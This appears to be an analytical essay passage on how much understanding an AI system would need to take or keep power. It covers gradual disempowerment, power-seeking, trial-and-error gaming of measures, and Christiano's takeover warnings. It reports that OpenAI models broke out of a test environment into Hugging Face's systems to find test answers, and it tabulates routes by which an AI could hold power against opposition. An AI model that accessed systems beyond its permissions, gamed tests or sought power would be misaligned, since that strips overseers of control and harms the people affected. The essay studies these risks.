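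The condition matters because a system that can't represent what power would do for it has no reason to seek any. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, cuts off one town during certain storms. The AI does harm, but it doesn't look for more computers or resist when engineers replace it, so it can do only as much damage as the power it already has allows.

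Carlsmith's standard for strategic awareness is "about as well as humans can", so his dangerous system must understand power at a human level. Its understanding of many other subjects can be shallow, since he doesn't require it to match people at everything. The system might still lose, because it could outperform the best individuals without outperforming large organisations that have good technology, including their own AI systems.

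Something without understanding can still survive determined opposition. Influenza has no model of doctors, but it mutates constantly, and the strains that a vaccine misses go on to spread. This brute-force search works because billions of failed variants don't stop the others from spreading. A system in charge of a port would probably lose the port after its first serious failure. Influenza also doesn't decide what its hosts do with their money or machines, so it persists without controlling very much.

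### Predicting and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting what will happen and steering the world by finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Under this definition, a system that could take and keep power against resistance would be hard to call unintelligent.

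To outmanoeuvre humanity, a system would have to predict how governments, companies and crowds would respond to each of its moves, and choose moves that would still achieve its goals. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a system that could do this would understand people in the only sense that affects who wins, even if it had no feelings or represented people in some alien way.

This is close to the ability-based account of understanding and has the same problem: a single success may come from a narrow ability. The program that beat KataGo was very good at predicting and steering KataGo, yet played Go like a beginner. Similarly, a system might defeat a government by exploiting a single weakness while knowing very little about politics.

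Unlike a game of Go, politics continues after one side wins. A government that loses once can find out why and prepare for the next attempt. A system may therefore take power with a single trick, but to keep it, the system must predict people who now know the trick, unless the first defeat leaves them unable to respond.

### Giving power away

People could also lose control without a contest, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they can't run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of the country's income has gone to workers for over a century. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and his co-authors think AI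 could undo this in steps:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at more and more jobs. Companies that insist on human decisions fall behind those that don't.
2. Employers and students see this coming and invest less in human skills, so there are fewer trained people to go back to.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers have less influence over what companies make. Strikes lose their force because employers don't need the strikers.
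4. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers. States that live on oil money already tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Automated police and soldiers also remove a check on rulers, because human ones can refuse orders.
5. AI produces and spreads more of what people read, watch and believe. In the past, a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but a belief that machines spread doesn't need thriving followers.
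6. Each change weakens the remedy for another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.

For a while, people might be richer and safer than ever while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. If relative disempowerment comes first, people may not resist much until they have few means to do so.

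None of these steps requires a system that wants power or could answer Carlsmith's questions about it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional, involving many systems, and not tied to a fixed level of competence.

The scenario assumes AI that can do nearly all mental work, and on an ability-based account such systems would understand their own tasks as well as people do. But they might not understand the combined effect of their work. A system handling insurance claims and another running a supply chain wouldn't need to understand what happens to people when machines do all of it. People might not understand it either. Christiano, the AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of chatbots on human feedback, predicted in October 2026 that people would soon find large parts of AI development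 "extremely hard" to follow, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. So machines that understand society poorly could end up running it, partly because people had come to understand it less too.

### Cheap enough to put in charge

Employers compare costs, and an AI system can cost less than a human even if it understands the work less well. Suppose a human clerk costs an insurer $30 per claim and gets 2% of claims wrong, while an AI system costs $1 and gets 8% wrong. If each mistake costs the insurer $200, the total cost per claim is $34 with the clerk and $17 with the AI. The insurer halves its costs by using a system that makes four times as many mistakes. The clerk becomes cheaper only if a mistake costs the insurer more than about $483, which may never happen if customers bear most of the loss.

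An average like this leaves out rare disasters. One morning of bad trading nearly ruined Knight Capital, and companies that hand too much over to AI too early may fail before they hand over the rest. AI shopkeepers still lose money, so competition doesn't yet force anyone to use them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and his co-authors, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption.

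Reversing the handover could be very hard. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually have no other options, and that the collective system they had built would be able to stop them. The lack of options alone could prevent a reversal. A hospital that dismissed its schedulers ten years ago can't easily rehire them, and a country that gives up AI while others keep using it falls behind.

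A collection of AI systems without strategic awareness would do nothing to stop most governments from acting together, so it would keep power only as long as people failed to coordinate. Kulveit and his co-authors think that failure is likely, because any limit on AI means giving up some profit or military strength, which creates a reason to get around it.

### What trial and error can reach

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how society could lose its direction without any machine planning it. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. But trial and error isn't enough to help him work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether you have succeeded. For that, you have to understand what you are doing and why it should turn out well.

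Reported crime can fall without any crime being prevented. AI widens this gap between the measure and the goal because it can try so many strategies for improving a score. This is the problem of missing verifiers at the scale of a society. A police force trying to reduce complaints may start by catching burglars and later find that discouraging complaints is easier. At first, people notice and choose a better measure. Christiano expected that choosing measures would eventually become too complicated for people and would itself be left to trial and error. Systems that didn't understand what any of the measures were for would then determine society's direction.

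In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson pointed out that a system that learns only by trial and error would have to cause a public outcry, probably several, before it learned to avoid a particular kind of harm. People could switch it off in the meantime. This is a good objection to such a system, but it is weaker against one that can predict the outcry, though that system already understands something about people.

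Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that the halfway stage would last. He thought that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, and that people who could no longer undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the stage might be brief.

The second half of Christiano's essay depends on systems that understand the world. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would have a reason to perform well, so training might produce such systems unintentionally. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. If these systems were widespread when a war or a natural disaster struck, people might be unable to recover control. Generals might find that their automated army ignored orders. By then the systems would need something very like strategic awareness.

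### The warning of November 2026

Christiano's recent warnings are about very capable systems. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In the transcript, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he describes a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought the chance of this would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He expects them to be more careful but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

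He has no quantitative model and calls any such number a subjective opinion. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), reports that he also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This higher figure is for AI having that capability, whereas the September estimates are for a loss of control actually happening.

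Christiano's warning is about systems that are much better than people at almost everything, so it is not evidence that a system with poor understanding could take over. He fears that these systems would not have the goal of doing what people want, because training rewards them for high scores. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon* (2026), he said in his second lecture that if progress continues as it has since 2018, there could be billions of them in four years, all thinking far faster than people.

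His main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. The introduction to the lectures says the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the models didn't come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Those differences are large, because a model can seek access to improve a test score without any idea of what lasting power would be good for.

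Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, puts human extinction by AI in the same class as an alien invasion. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls the risk made up and says people believe in it mainly because of films and science fiction. But a fear that comes from fiction can still be justified, and the break-in at Hugging Face was real.

### Too clever to misunderstand?

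In some well-known stories, a superintelligent machine ruins the world by taking an instruction too literally. Asked to stop climate change, for example, it kills everyone who burns fuel. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker ridiculed such stories for requiring a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to make elementary mistakes about what people meant. He also doubted that people would give a machine so much power without testing it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has similarly argued that a machine couldn't surpass human intelligence in general and still lack common sense about its instructions.

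Pinker and Mitchell are right to reject the story of the literal-minded machine that outperforms people at everything. If abilities are the test of understanding, the story contradicts itself, because such a machine would also be better than people at working out what a request means. Carlsmith notes that a system that plainly misread what people wanted would be of little use, so nobody would knowingly deploy it.

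However, a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. A swindler may know exactly what a lonely widower hopes for and use that knowledge to empty his bank account. When the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton introduced Christiano in Toronto, he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026).

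Pinker accepts the same distinction but concludes from it that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. Carlsmith answers that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. More money, computers and time help with nearly any goal, so a system with strategic awareness and the wrong goal would have a reason to seek them. The objection from common sense doesn't apply to this version of the danger, because the system understands people well.

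A second version remains plausible because real systems have uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was far better at unfamiliar games than at office work. A system like that could misread an important instruction while running something dangerous and cause a terrible accident. It would probably have trouble holding on to power afterwards, because that requires judging what people will do, and it would be bad at this.

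The gradual handover also remains possible even if no system misreads anything, because each system can do what its owner asked and still contribute to a combined result that no one asked for.

### Can institutions withhold power?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate gives intelligence too much importance and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. People can do far more today than their ancestors could 10,000 years ago because they have better tools, although their brains are much the same. A more capable AI system doesn't automatically become more powerful. Owners, courts and regulators decide whether it may sign contracts, move money or run a power station, and they can limit its permissions and audit what it does.

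Intelligence doesn't guarantee power. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Institutions already withhold power from machines. Andon Labs, for example, let Luna recommend dismissing a worker but left the decision to people.

Withholding power from a system becomes harder as it becomes more useful. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees don't care about helping anyone, but they will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. Sooner or later somebody will give them more influence in return for more help, and will outcompete people who refuse to. Countries have sometimes resisted this kind of competitive pressure, though. They have held back from human cloning, and several cut back on nuclear power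 after accidents.

Rules also can't keep power from a system that is able to take it. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Intelligence is one way of getting power, so institutions would have to secure their computers as well as decide what AI is allowed to do.

Institutions might also keep power from AI but lose it to the companies that own the AI. Stephen Casper, who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, is not very worried about a rogue superintelligence, according to Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. He worries more about a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI and a public that has grown feeble, and he wants taxes and regulation to restrain those companies. In that future, the AI may need very little understanding of power because its owners would already have it.

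### How much each route requires

What a system has to understand depends on how it gets power and on how hard people try to take it back:

| Route | Its task | People | Its own situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hand over power and never organise to reclaim it | Enough to be worth the price | Very little | None |
| It pursues measured targets by trial and error | Which actions change the measure | How they usually react | None |
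| It wins once through a single weakness | Deep, but only around that weakness | Enough to predict a few responses | Little |
| It keeps power while people organise against it | Broad, including everything it needs to keep running | At least as good as its opponents', and constantly updated | Good |

To understand its own situation, a system must know what it is, what it depends on and who could stop it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) connects Carlsmith's concept of strategic awareness with the more basic requirement that a system know it is an AI and whether it is still in training. The Claude model that mistook the real internet for a copy would have been poorly placed to defend any power it had taken.

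A system could rely on human supporters for some of the understanding in the last row, as the heir to the shipping company relies on his managers. Christiano expects that many people would sympathise with AI systems in a conflict. But supporters can change sides, and a system that couldn't tell when they were about to do so would keep power only as long as they chose to support it.

None of the four routes requires an understanding of what is worth doing. A group of systems could keep income, health and reported happiness rising for years without understanding why people wanted to measure these things. That lack of understanding might be a disaster for the people living under the systems, but it wouldn't make the systems easier to remove.
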